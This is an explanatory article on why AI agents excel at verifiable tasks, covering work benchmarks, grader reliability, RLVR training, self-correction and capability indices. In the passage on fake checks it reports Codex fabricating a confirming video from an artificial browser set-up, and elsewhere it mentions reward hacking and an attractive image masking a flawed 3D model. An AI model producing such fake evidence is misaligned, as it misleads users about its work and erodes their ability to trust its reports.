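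Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls the RLI result a "large and important gain" and thinks it shows by itself that Fable 5.2 can do tasks that were previously impossible. The post also notes that Opus 5.5 still leads Fable 5.2 on two other tests in which a judge evaluates the finished work. One of them, AA-Briefcase, gives agents hundreds of emails, chat messages and company documents and asks for work such as financial models and board presentations. Fable 5.2's advantage on freelance projects therefore doesn't extend to all judged work. Mowshowitz also still prefers Opus 5.5 for editing.

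### What goes wrong

A reader's comment under the October article by Hong and colleagues breaks down the failures of the first agents tested on the RLI. The work was below professional standard in 45.6% of the failures and incomplete or malformed in 35.7%. Newer agents seem to finish more of their work, which makes the remaining faults harder to spot.

One RLI client wanted a model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but on a closer look the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. Another client supplied a scanned floor plan and asked for a redesigned bathroom, including realistic pictures based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a picture attractive enough that a client who looked only at it might have paid for the work, but its actual 3D model was untextured and misshapen.

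Agents can also answer a client's question correctly but leave out something the client needs to know. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of professional tax work, Anna, a client, asks whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. Homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they have lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. Anna moved out in August 2024. An agent correctly told her that either date would qualify but didn't warn her that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. Sales can be delayed or fall through, so a good adviser would have mentioned the deadline without being asked.

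### Hard to check, or just long and unfamiliar?

The length of a freelance project doesn't explain well why models fail at it. The RLI records how long each project took the professional, so the Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons like METR's. It couldn't, because the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Current agents can't transcribe music, which takes a professional little time, but they can finish in minutes some digital art or coding work that would take a person hours.

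Models can also do well on work that people have to judge. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from many occupations, experts in each field grade the results. GPT-5.2 matched human experts on it, and Opus 4.6 probably did better, according to Epoch AI. Ho attributes these results to benchmarks favouring "clean", self-contained tasks, whereas real work is messier. If Ho is right, a model may write as good a report as a professional when somebody has already decided what the report is for and gathered the material.

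Agents can still fail at tasks that are easy to check. EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA, which Artificial Analysis (2026) runs, tests agents on office tasks in business software with 512 tools and 164 database tables. A program then inspects the database, so grading doesn't depend on human taste. If the task is to refund an order, for example, the program can check that the customer got back the right amount, that the refund followed company policy and that the agent didn't change anything else. Claude Fable 5 led in July 2026 with only 51%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 50%.

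One reason is that many of the actions can't be undone, so the agent can't keep trying until a check passes. A program can easily grade the result, but the agent gets much less help while it works, as in ProgramBench.

Agents have also been bad at using software made for people. In February, Ho cited a finding that METR's time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks done by looking at a screen. ChatGPT Atlas failed at copying footnotes, which takes more patience than judgment and which a person can check in minutes. This weakness is shrinking. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long per task.

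Specialist work is also difficult because it requires a lot of expert knowledge. The research firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx from 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design, law, biology and trading, with help from 14 specialist companies. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%, the reverse of their order in Epoch's study. Both models lost some points because their companies' safety filters block some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment.

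GDPx covers only the fields where Kan and colleagues expect the most advanced AI to matter most, so a score of 19.3% is weak evidence of what share of all work AI can do. They chose this approach deliberately, and criticise GDPval and another broad benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, for selecting fields by their share of the economy or from the US government's catalogue of occupations.

### What each test counts as success

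The scores differ partly because the tests have different rules for what counts as a finished task.

| Test | Tasks | Rule for success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's October study | 11 tasks from one research group | Meets every requirement for an employee | 65% of requirements on average |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | People find it at least as good as a professional's work | 41.3% of projects |
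| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 specialist fields | Pass or fail in law and finance, by default | 19.3% |
| DAYJOB: Tax | 50 tax assignments | Meets 95% of a rubric | 10.8% of attempts |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA | Office tasks in 8 areas | A program finds the right final state | 51% |

The 10.8% on the tax test belongs to Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model than Fable 5.1, which scored 9.6%. It looks dismal beside Fable 5.2's 82% at Epoch, but similar work could earn both numbers. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally important requirements, and an agent has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one. Its average score is 82%. To reach 95%, it has to meet at least 19 of the 20, and the chance of that is

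0.82²⁰ + 20 × 0.18 × 0.82¹⁹ ≈ 0.10

The same agent would therefore pass about 10% of its assignments. The calculation is simplified, but it shows that an average score and a pass rate shouldn't be compared on the same scale.

The tests also leave out most of the conversation that real work involves. Epoch's agents couldn't ask anyone which of two findings mattered more, as a new employee would. The RLI's agents got criticism from another AI instead of from the client. How much a conversation would help seems to depend on the model. Forty comments weren't enough to fix the article by Opus 4.5. But Mollick (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2 fixed a dull course website within minutes of hearing what was wrong, although it hadn't noticed the problems itself.

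### Would people meet the same standard?

Epoch holds its employees to the same rubric, so people must be able to meet it eventually, though not necessarily on the first try. Ho usually gets many helpful comments on a draft, and an employee whose first draft scored 82% might revise it. The fairest comparison would give people and models one attempt each, with graders who don't know whether a person or a model wrote the draft.

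The RLI uses a professional's work as the standard, so that work would score 100% by definition, but another professional might score lower. Suppose two equally good freelancers did every project, and graders called 20% of the pairs ties and divided the rest evenly. Each freelancer's work would be at least as good as the other's on 60% of the projects, so a score of 60% would mean parity. Fable 5.2's 41.3% would then be closer to a typical professional's score than it sounds. But if graders call nearly every pair of acceptable results a tie, parity would be close to 100%, and the agent would still be far behind. Giving the same briefs to a second group of freelancers would show which case is closer to the truth.

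Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* includes human scores. Every, a media and software company, had a document-sharing app that kept crashing, and it asked senior engineers to rewrite the faulty system. Two human rewrites scored 89 and 96 out of 100. Models now start from the same code and are graded with the same rubric. The human scores show that people can do very well on the benchmark, but Every used those two rewrites to calibrate the rubric, so they were almost bound to score well.

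### Do graders agree with one another?

Qualified people often disagree about whether work is good enough, as METR's maintainers did over human patches that their own projects had already accepted. Some of that disagreement is legitimate, because clients and editors want different things. A small difference between two models on a judged test may therefore depend on who graded the work.

The rate at which graders agree is also misleading when nearly all the work fails. Two graders who each accept 2.5% of projects at random will agree on about 95% of them, because both will usually reject the work. If each accepts 41.3% at random, they will agree only about 52% of the time. Early RLI scores were so low that almost any competent grader would have reached the same overall conclusion. As agents improve, more projects will be close calls, so agreement between graders will matter more.

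Another way to measure AI's work is to ask the people who do the job. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of evaluations by workers, covering more than 3,000 tasks, to test whether AI automation arrives in sudden surges on a few tasks or as a gradual improvement across many. A large sample reduces the effect of any one unusual grader, but it can't correct for faults in the AI's work that most graders miss.

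An AI judge would be far cheaper than human evaluators, so the Center for AI Safety built an agent to grade RLI projects. The Center adjusted the agent's threshold until its overall acceptance rate on four older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then tested the agent on two newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators accepted | AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

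The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. It could help developers tell which of two models is better, but it greatly overestimated how much work the models could do. GDPval's automated grader comes closer to human performance, agreeing with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agree with one another. OpenAI still doesn't consider it a full substitute for expert graders.

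The Center's explanation is that judging a freelance project properly requires many of the same skills as doing it. The judge has to open the files in professional software, navigate the software and inspect the work as a client would. A judge that can't use 3D software won't discover that GPT-5.5's attractive bathroom picture is almost unrelated to the 3D model it is supposed to show.

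## Why are agents strongest where answers can be checked?

When answers can be checked easily and reliably, an AI company can automatically reward a model for correct ones during training, and the agent can later check its own work on new tasks and correct its mistakes. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, had underestimated coding agents partly by overlooking that these two effects add up. But checkable tasks also tend to be easy to split into small jobs, common in training data and valuable to business customers, and each of these traits could explain some of the agents' success.

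### How training rewards a correct program

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection of human writing. In a later stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when an automatic check accepts its answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists some suitable checks: tests for code, proof checkers for logic, database lookups for factual questions and the final result for games. Willison quotes Karpathy as writing in December 2025 that RLVR had become a major new stage of training that year. Karpathy also wrote that models trained this way had worked out strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

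A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Suppose the task is to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. One update goes like this:

1. The model writes four programs. One uses the full rule: a leap year is divisible by 4, but not by 100 unless it is also divisible by 400. The other three only check whether the year is divisible by 4.
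2. A test suite runs each program on the years 2024, 2000 and 1900. The short rule gets 1900 wrong, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.43. The correct program gets an "advantage" of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each.
4. The software adjusts the model so that it becomes slightly more likely to produce the text of the correct program and slightly less likely to produce the others.

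A model that used the full rule 25% of the time before the update might use it 26% of the time afterwards. The method is designed to limit how much one update can change the model, so the model learns through repeated updates over a great many tasks.

*Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026) uses a version of GRPO that samples eight attempts per task and gives every piece of text in an attempt the same advantage. A pointless comment in the correct leap-year program therefore becomes more likely too. Over many updates, though, the line with the full rule will appear in successful programs much more consistently than the comment.

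The model learns almost nothing about a task from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. *RePO* (2025) notes that this is a particular problem when tasks are much too easy or too hard. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will fail about 92% of the time (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92). If it solves the task half the time, all eight will get the same reward in fewer than 1% of groups. So this kind of training needs both a good check and a model that succeeds occasionally.

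The check also has to cover what matters. If the test suite had left out 1900, all four programs would have earned a reward of 1, and training would not have favored the full rule. That case is harmless, but the same problem becomes harmful in reward hacking, where training makes a model better at passing the check without doing the task.

### Correcting mistakes along the way

In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, used a coding agent to speed up Liquid, open-source software that fills in web page templates. He gave the agent a script that ran 974 tests and measured speed. Willison reports that after about 120 automated experiments, Liquid ran 53% faster on its benchmarks, even though hundreds of people had already worked on the code over 20 years. The agent could use the script to check whether each change broke something or made Liquid faster, without asking anyone.

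Arithmetic shows why checking helps so much. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, one wrong step ruins it, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. Without correction, the chance of finishing the job correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Now suppose a check catches 95% of errors and the agent fixes all of those. Then only 0.05% of steps stay wrong (0.01 × 0.05), and the chance of success rises to 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. The table shows the same calculation for other checks and for a longer job.

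| Share of errors caught and fixed | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 95% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Whether a job succeeds depends on the errors that go unnoticed. With a check that catches half of all errors, 39% of the 100-step jobs end with at least one hidden mistake. The agent will probably still report success, because it has fixed every error it saw. On the longer job, even a check that catches 95% of errors leaves at least one hidden mistake 39% of the time.

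The calculation assumes that fixes always work and break nothing else, and that the check never rejects correct work. If only half the fixes worked, the 95% would drop to 59%. The most doubtful assumption is that errors are independent. An agent that misunderstands a request may write tests with the same misunderstanding. If that happened in one job out of ten, the 95% would fall to about 86%, and running the same tests again wouldn't help. Greenblatt suggests having several AIs write the tests, which should help as long as they don't all make the same mistake.

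An agent can also produce a fake check, so a user can't rely on its checks without some way to verify them. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex in 2025 which change to a program had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and reported that a test confirmed it. Luu asked for proof, and Codex supplied a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the video came from an artificial browser set-up Codex had built to produce that result. The next change Codex named was the right one, and Luu still thought the agent had saved a lot of time.

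### Choosing among many attempts

A good check also lets an agent benefit from attempting the same problem many times, as the contest systems did. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) cites results on mathematics and programming benchmarks where a model's outputs included correct solutions, but a verifier was needed to find them.

The number of attempts an agent needs depends on how accurate the check is. Let ρ be the correlation between a check's scores and the real quality of the work, so a perfect check has ρ = 1. According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), an agent with an imperfect check needs roughly N^(1/ρ²) attempts to do as well as it would with N attempts and a perfect check. With ρ = 0.8, matching the best of 100 attempts would take about 1,300. With ρ = 0.5, it would take 100 million. The formula is an approximation, but it explains why an agent can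 find a faster routine by brute force but not a better essay. Running time is easy to measure accurately, whereas any automatic score for an essay is only loosely related to its quality.

### Is it the training or the correcting?

Greenblatt tries to separate the two effects by sorting tasks into three groups: those an agent can check for itself, those only the company can check (for example, because it has the answers), and those hard for anyone to check. The company can train a model on the first two groups, but an agent can correct itself during a task only if the task is in the first group. Greenblatt's impression is that performance drops much more between the first group and the second than between the second and the third. If so, most of the advantage comes from self-correction.

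Results from the two benchmarks on rebuilding programs fit this view. Claude Opus 4.7 did far better on MirrorCode, where it could run many of the tests, than on ProgramBench, where it couldn't run any, though the benchmarks also differed in other ways.

Mathematics fits this pattern less well. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, distinguishes a coding task that comes with its own tests from a mathematics contest, where checking an answer requires an answer key that the contestant can't see. Models have become extremely good at problems without a visible answer key too. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 without access to the answers. This may be because a model can invent partial checks, such as trying a formula on small numbers. Kim argues that agents can benefit from building such checks for parts of a problem. Whether an agent can check its own work therefore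 depends on the agent as well as the task, and Greenblatt's second group may shrink as models improve.

### Wei's and Karpathy's predictions

Wei's "verifier's law" states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei predicts that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, and that it will do so within a few years for tasks with all five of Wei's properties, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. Essays are much harder to verify, since checking every statement in one can take longer than writing it. Wei expects AI to become much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others, giving its intelligence a "jagged edge".

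Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is limited because, as Wei acknowledges, a benchmark that was hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so existing benchmarks include few of the tasks on which the law predicts slow progress. The law also sets no deadline for most tasks, so a failure today can't refute it. In July 2026, for example, the best agent scored only 51% on office tasks that a program could grade. The law is better described as a useful rule of thumb.

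Karpathy makes a similar argument by comparing AI with earlier software. In the 1980s, computers automated work that people could specify exactly, such as bookkeeping. AI automates work that people can verify, because a model can practise it. A model has to learn other skills by imitating human examples, which Karpathy considers a weaker method, or by generalising from other tasks. Karpathy therefore expects AI to lag at creative and strategic work, and at tasks that require common sense and knowledge of a particular situation.

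Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include getting people to spend more time watching videos. A company can measure viewing time precisely, but a model that maximises it won't necessarily make anything worth watching. A model can optimise a measure well even if the measure doesn't reflect what people want.

### Are checkable tasks just easier to split up?

One reader replied to Greenblatt that agents may do well on huge software projects mainly because the work is easy to delegate. Rebuilding an existing program, for example, would suit a very large team whose members each stay for a few days and finish one piece. Each newcomer picks a failing test, runs the original program to see the correct behavior, writes the missing code and runs the other tests to check that nothing else has broken. Since nobody has to understand the whole program, a project that would take one person a year might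 require each worker, or each agent, to work competently for only a few days at a stretch.

This explanation also predicts how agents fail. A team like that would probably write hard-to-maintain code and make many mistakes in anything the tests don't cover, much as agents do.

Greenblatt broadly agreed and thought the agents' time horizon might be only a few days if measured this way. But agents may be better suited than people to this way of working, because they can take in the state of a project very quickly if someone has written it down clearly, and many copies can work at once. Agents with a short horizon could therefore still have large practical effects.

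Programming contests help separate the two explanations. A crowd could try many ideas for a hard contest problem at once, but someone would still have to find the one that works. Ease of delegation is therefore a poor explanation for OpenAI's win in the 2026 AtCoder algorithm division, though it may well explain much of the agents' success on projects that would take people months.

Checking and delegation are also hard to separate, because a good check can make a job easier to divide. For example, the copies of Claude that built a C compiler could divide up the Linux bugs only after Carlini gave them a way to test which files were at fault.

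### Familiar code and paying customers

Models may have been trained on more examples of the tasks they do well. In October 2025, Willison quoted Karpathy as saying that agents were very good at boilerplate, the standard code that appears all over the internet, but "net unhelpful" on nanochat, Karpathy's own project of about 8,000 lines. The agents kept misreading its unusual code as if it followed the usual conventions.

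By March 2026, Karpathy had built a system in which an agent ran hundreds of experiments to find better ways of training nanochat. The project was still unusual, but the agent now had a measurable result to improve. The models had also improved in those five months, so we can't tell how much the measurement helped. But the experiments suggest that unfamiliar code is less of an obstacle than it was.

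The amount of training data can't be the whole explanation. The internet contains vastly more essays and reports than machine-checked proofs, yet AI has written proofs of famous theorems and still falls short of Epoch's standard for a short research report. Memorisation also didn't determine which programs agents could rebuild in MirrorCode.

Coding's commercial value probably also explains some of the progress. In April 2026, Karpathy gave two reasons why coding agents had improved so rapidly. Tests provide clear rewards, and coding is so valuable to business customers that AI companies put the largest share of their teams to work on improving it. Because coding has both advantages, it's hard to tell how much of the progress is due to checkability. But commercial value alone doesn't seem to be enough, since clients also pay tax advisers and lawyers well, and the best agents still score low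 on demanding tests of that work.

### Do agents notice their own mistakes?

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that models lack abilities that human text rarely reveals, which it calls "cognitive dark matter". The most relevant one here is metacognition, or monitoring one's own performance. A published essay doesn't show the moments when its author felt unsure, noticed a mistake or abandoned an approach.

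In their main example, they asked several models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, for a web page where people could practise three chess endgames that White can win in one move. The models wrote good code for the board and the draggable pieces, but they often included illegal positions, such as one in which it is White's turn and Black is already in check. Claude Code had already loaded a chess library that could test whether a position was legal, but it didn't use the library for that, even after repeated failures.

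This case is informative because the task was easy to check and the agent had the means to check it. A check helps only if something prompts the agent to run it. When a programmer supplies a test suite and asks for every test to pass, the request makes up for some of the missing self-monitoring. Weak self-monitoring may therefore help explain why agents depend so much on tests.

Mineault and colleagues also offer statistical evidence, which is less convincing. They divide each model's 80% time horizon by its 50% horizon. If the risk of a fatal mistake stayed constant during a task, this ratio would be about 0.3. They find a ratio of about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos, and 0.04 for people. They think the human ratio is so low because people notice their mistakes and recover from them. The models' ratio hardly changed while their 50% horizon grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, which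 suggests that models came to make fewer mistakes without getting better at recovering from them.

But a low ratio can also occur because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty for AI, which makes success fall slowly with length even for a worker who never corrects mistakes. The ratio may also be less stable than it looks. METR's February estimates for Opus 4.6 (1 hour 3 minutes and 14 hours 30 minutes) give a ratio of about 0.07, much closer to the human figure.

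Newer models also seem to check their work more. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Corwin compared models on building a game. An Opus model barely playtested its game, while Claude Fable 5 played the one it built. Corwin still found sideways cars in Fable's game the next morning. He concluded that the unsolved problem is how to judge a game automatically, for example by checking that the boat is in the water and the cars are on the road.

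### Uneven ability in a very small network

Nobody knows exactly what a large model has learned, which makes its failures hard to trace. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) avoided this problem by training very small networks on an invented game with known rules.

In each round, the network is given a board with four weights placed in five slots. Only the total weight in slot 1 matters. The board is low if that total is 1 or less, high if it is 2 or more, and neutral in between. A hidden switch turns on after a high board, turns off after a low one and otherwise stays as it was. When the switch is on, the next board is twice as likely to be high as low, and when it is off, the reverse is true. The network has to predict the odds for the next board, so it has to add up the weights in slot 1 and keep track of the switch.

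Tsiokos trained the networks only on these predictions and then tested which slot totals could be read from their internal states. The predictions required only the slot-1 total, which a simple classifier could read 97–98% of the time. Its accuracy on the other four totals fell from 24–37% to 5–10% during training.

On average, their predictions were almost perfect, but on the worst sequences they were as far off as if the network had the switch in the wrong position. Most mistakes about individual boards came near the boundaries between categories. In one set of three networks, 433 of the 473 misread boards were in a narrow band around these boundaries, though the band contained less than 4% of all boards.

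Further experiments changed one thing at a time and kept the training data the same:

- Feeding a network's own estimate of the slot totals into its prediction reduced the misread boards by a factor of between 1.3 and 17.
- When Tsiokos supplied the exact totals, with a separate input for each possible value, the three networks misread 0, 0 and 2 boards. With the same totals supplied as ordinary numbers, they misread 317, 121 and 10.
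- Tsiokos took networks that added perfectly and trained them further on predictions alone. After a single update, they got all the totals right on only 13, 2 and 11 of 128 test boards.

Every prediction in this game has an exact right answer and a computer can generate unlimited examples, yet the networks' ability was still uneven. Easy checking therefore doesn't guarantee even ability. Gaps in the data can't fully explain this unevenness, since the same data produced very different error rates. The last experiment also raises the possibility that rewarding only a final result could damage a skill the model already had.

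This study supports only limited conclusions. Its networks had about 40,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned, and it is untested whether large models behave the same way. Tsiokos trained only three networks for each condition. They learned by predicting outcomes instead of through RLVR, and the study included no hard-to-check task for comparison. It also left some failures unexplained, including 19 of the 42 bad sequences that Tsiokos examined closely.

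### Rewards for work that people judge

If the lack of a check holds models back on work that requires judgment, a better check should help. One way to build one is to have another model grade each answer against a checklist. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) breaks a request into separate criteria, asks a model several times whether the answer meets each one, and gives partial credit.

For Anna, the client who asked when to sell her condo, a checklist might have four items: the answer gives the right tax result for each date, explains why, avoids jargon and warns about the later deadline. If a model wrote four answers and none mentioned the deadline, a pass-or-fail judge would reject them all, so the rewards would be identical and the model would learn nothing. With the checklist, the answers might score 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, and training would favour the best one. But the model still wouldn't learn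 to mention the deadline, because none of its answers did.

The grader is the weak point. Asking it several times reduces random errors but not consistent ones, such as a preference for confident writing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, ranks learned graders below tests and physical experiments because a model can learn to exploit such graders. It uses the term "reliability cliff" for the sharp drop in a reward's agreement with the truth once the reward can no longer be verified mechanically.

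When the Center for AI Safety tested an AI judge on freelance projects, the judge accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did. People must therefore have rejected roughly 65% or more of the projects it accepted. A company that used this judge for training would mostly be rewarding work that people would reject.

Some of the difficulty would remain even with an excellent grader. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* proves that when people disagree about the right answer, no verifier that always gives the same verdict on the same work can be completely accurate. Training could still make a model better at what most people want, but it could not make matters of taste as checkable as arithmetic.

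Imperfect graders can also help while an agent is working, as the second agent did when it acted as a demanding client on those freelance projects. Agents' scores on the projects have risen steeply since, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from training with graders.

### What made a boring game fun?

No program can directly measure whether a game is fun, so the strategy game described in *Battle Drones* (Willison, 2026) is a useful test of whether models can do well without a clear check. Claude Fable 5 built the first version in July, and it wasn't any fun. In October, Willison asked Claude Opus 5.5 to improve the graphics, units and balance. The game looked much better, but Willison soon got bored. Willison then asked the same model to make the game a lot more fun, and it succeeded after 12 hours of playtesting and rebalancing.

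The model didn't change between the last two versions, so new training can't explain the difference. It seems to come from a clearer goal and a lot of work at run time. The game already had a mode in which two computer players fought each other, so an agent could test it without a person. An agent can find out this way whether one strategy always wins or whether nothing happens for the first ten minutes, though it can't measure fun itself.

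However, 12 hours of testing wasn't always necessary. *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (Willison, 2026) describes a spot-the-difference game about trees that Claude wrote from a single prompt in an ordinary chat. Willison found it delightful and didn't ask for any changes. The model must already have learned something about what makes a small game enjoyable.

That sense doesn't seem to come with coding ability. GPT-6 Astra seems to Willison worse than Opus 5.5 at making games fun, though the two score similarly on FrontierCode. Epoch found an even clearer gap on its own work between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which perform similarly on many benchmarks. This fits Greenblatt's view that taste carries over poorly from one field to another and comes mostly from pretraining or practice in the field itself. Greenblatt estimated in the spring that pretraining was improving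 two to three times more slowly than AI overall, which would explain why judgment lags.

Several judged skills have improved quickly since then, including game design and 3D modelling. That could mean skills carry over better than Greenblatt thought, or that companies have started training models on those skills directly. Willison can't tell whether the progress in 3D modelling is a by-product of work on robotics or the other way round. A cleaner test would give one of two copies of the same model extra RLVR on code alone, then have people compare the copies' games, reports and designs without knowing which copy made which.

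## How does an AI's profile of abilities differ from a person's?

People have uneven abilities too, but someone who excels at one mental task is seldom as bad at another as an AI model can be. This difference has been hard to measure. The most common statistics compare AI models with one another, so they can't show whether a model's strengths and weaknesses resemble a person's. Researchers have proposed an index that compares models with people, but the published example covers only two models and two tests.

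### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that researchers have since found the same pattern across many tests, populations and cultures. Psychologists summarise it with a "general factor", or *g*. One way to calculate *g* is to find the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. This number typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation, and it helps predict people's education, job performance and health.

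Psychologists disagree about why *g*, the general factor in people's test scores, exists. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Others think that different tests draw on some of the same small abilities, or that abilities help one another develop, as when a child who reads well picks up more general knowledge. On those views, *g* is a useful summary of many abilities and doesn't cause any of them.

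Even with a strong general factor, individuals can be quite uneven. Suppose scores on a vocabulary test and a mental rotation test have a correlation of 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. Convert each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the population's average. The gap between one person's two z-scores then has a standard deviation of

√(2 × (1 − 0.5)) = 1

If scores follow a bell curve, about 32% of people will score at least one standard deviation higher on one test than on the other. About 5% will have a gap of at least two standard deviations, and about 0.3% will have a gap of at least three.

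### One factor across many models

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as people do on tests, and the correlation is often stronger than it is in people. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that one factor accounted for 66% of the variation in models' scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Krakauer reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a lower share, only about half.

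These percentages depend heavily on which models and tests are analysed. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that one 2023 study found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić and Gignac found one. Ilić and Gignac thought their tests might have been too similar, which would inflate the common factor. They declined to call this factor artificial general intelligence, partly because they would expect general intelligence to show up in spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

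A strong common factor is compatible with a very inhuman profile, as these invented scores show.

| | Programming test | Copying footnotes between documents |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 5% |
| Newer model | 50% | 10% |
| Newest model | 80% | 15% |
| Typical office worker | 5% | 95% |

The three models' scores on the two tests are perfectly correlated, so one factor captures all the variation between them. Yet every model scores higher than the office worker at programming and far lower at footnotes. Factor analysis doesn't show this because it first subtracts the models' average score on each test, and those averages are needed to compare the models with people.

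Comparing models of different ages also inflates the correlations. A 2025 model beats a 2020 model at nearly everything, so scores on different benchmarks rise together. Shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 4 to 16 for the same reason: both increase with age. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that correlations tend to be higher when benchmarks cover a wide range of model release dates.

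One remedy is to compare only models from the same period. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks. The common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when companies began releasing models trained to reason at length. This could mean models have become more specialised, but the later group had only four models, far too few to establish a trend, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

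### General ability or broad investment?

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so companies pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

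The largest pattern left after removing the common factor separates models that are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at one end were all Claude models and the five at the other were all OpenAI's, so the pattern was called "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models hadn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. This is slight evidence for the contingent world, though the pattern was only borderline distinguishable from noise and the models were from 2025 or earlier.

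A better test would use a benchmark unlike anything in the models' training. If the models with the highest general scores also did best on it, that would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what companies train their models on, so they can't tell which tasks are unfamiliar to the models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score for general capability. Its method, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark with the formula

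expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that controls how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and 72% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

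Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large table of results. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It reports that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Epoch also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from the benchmarks in one field (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*). A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well at mathematics as Epoch would expect from a model with a general score of 160.

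In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 for software. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, led the general index in November. At a rate of progress of 14 points a year, the six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and software scores equals about five months, which seems fairly modest.

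Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have long tended to score higher for software than overall and lower for mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since it was less than a point for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

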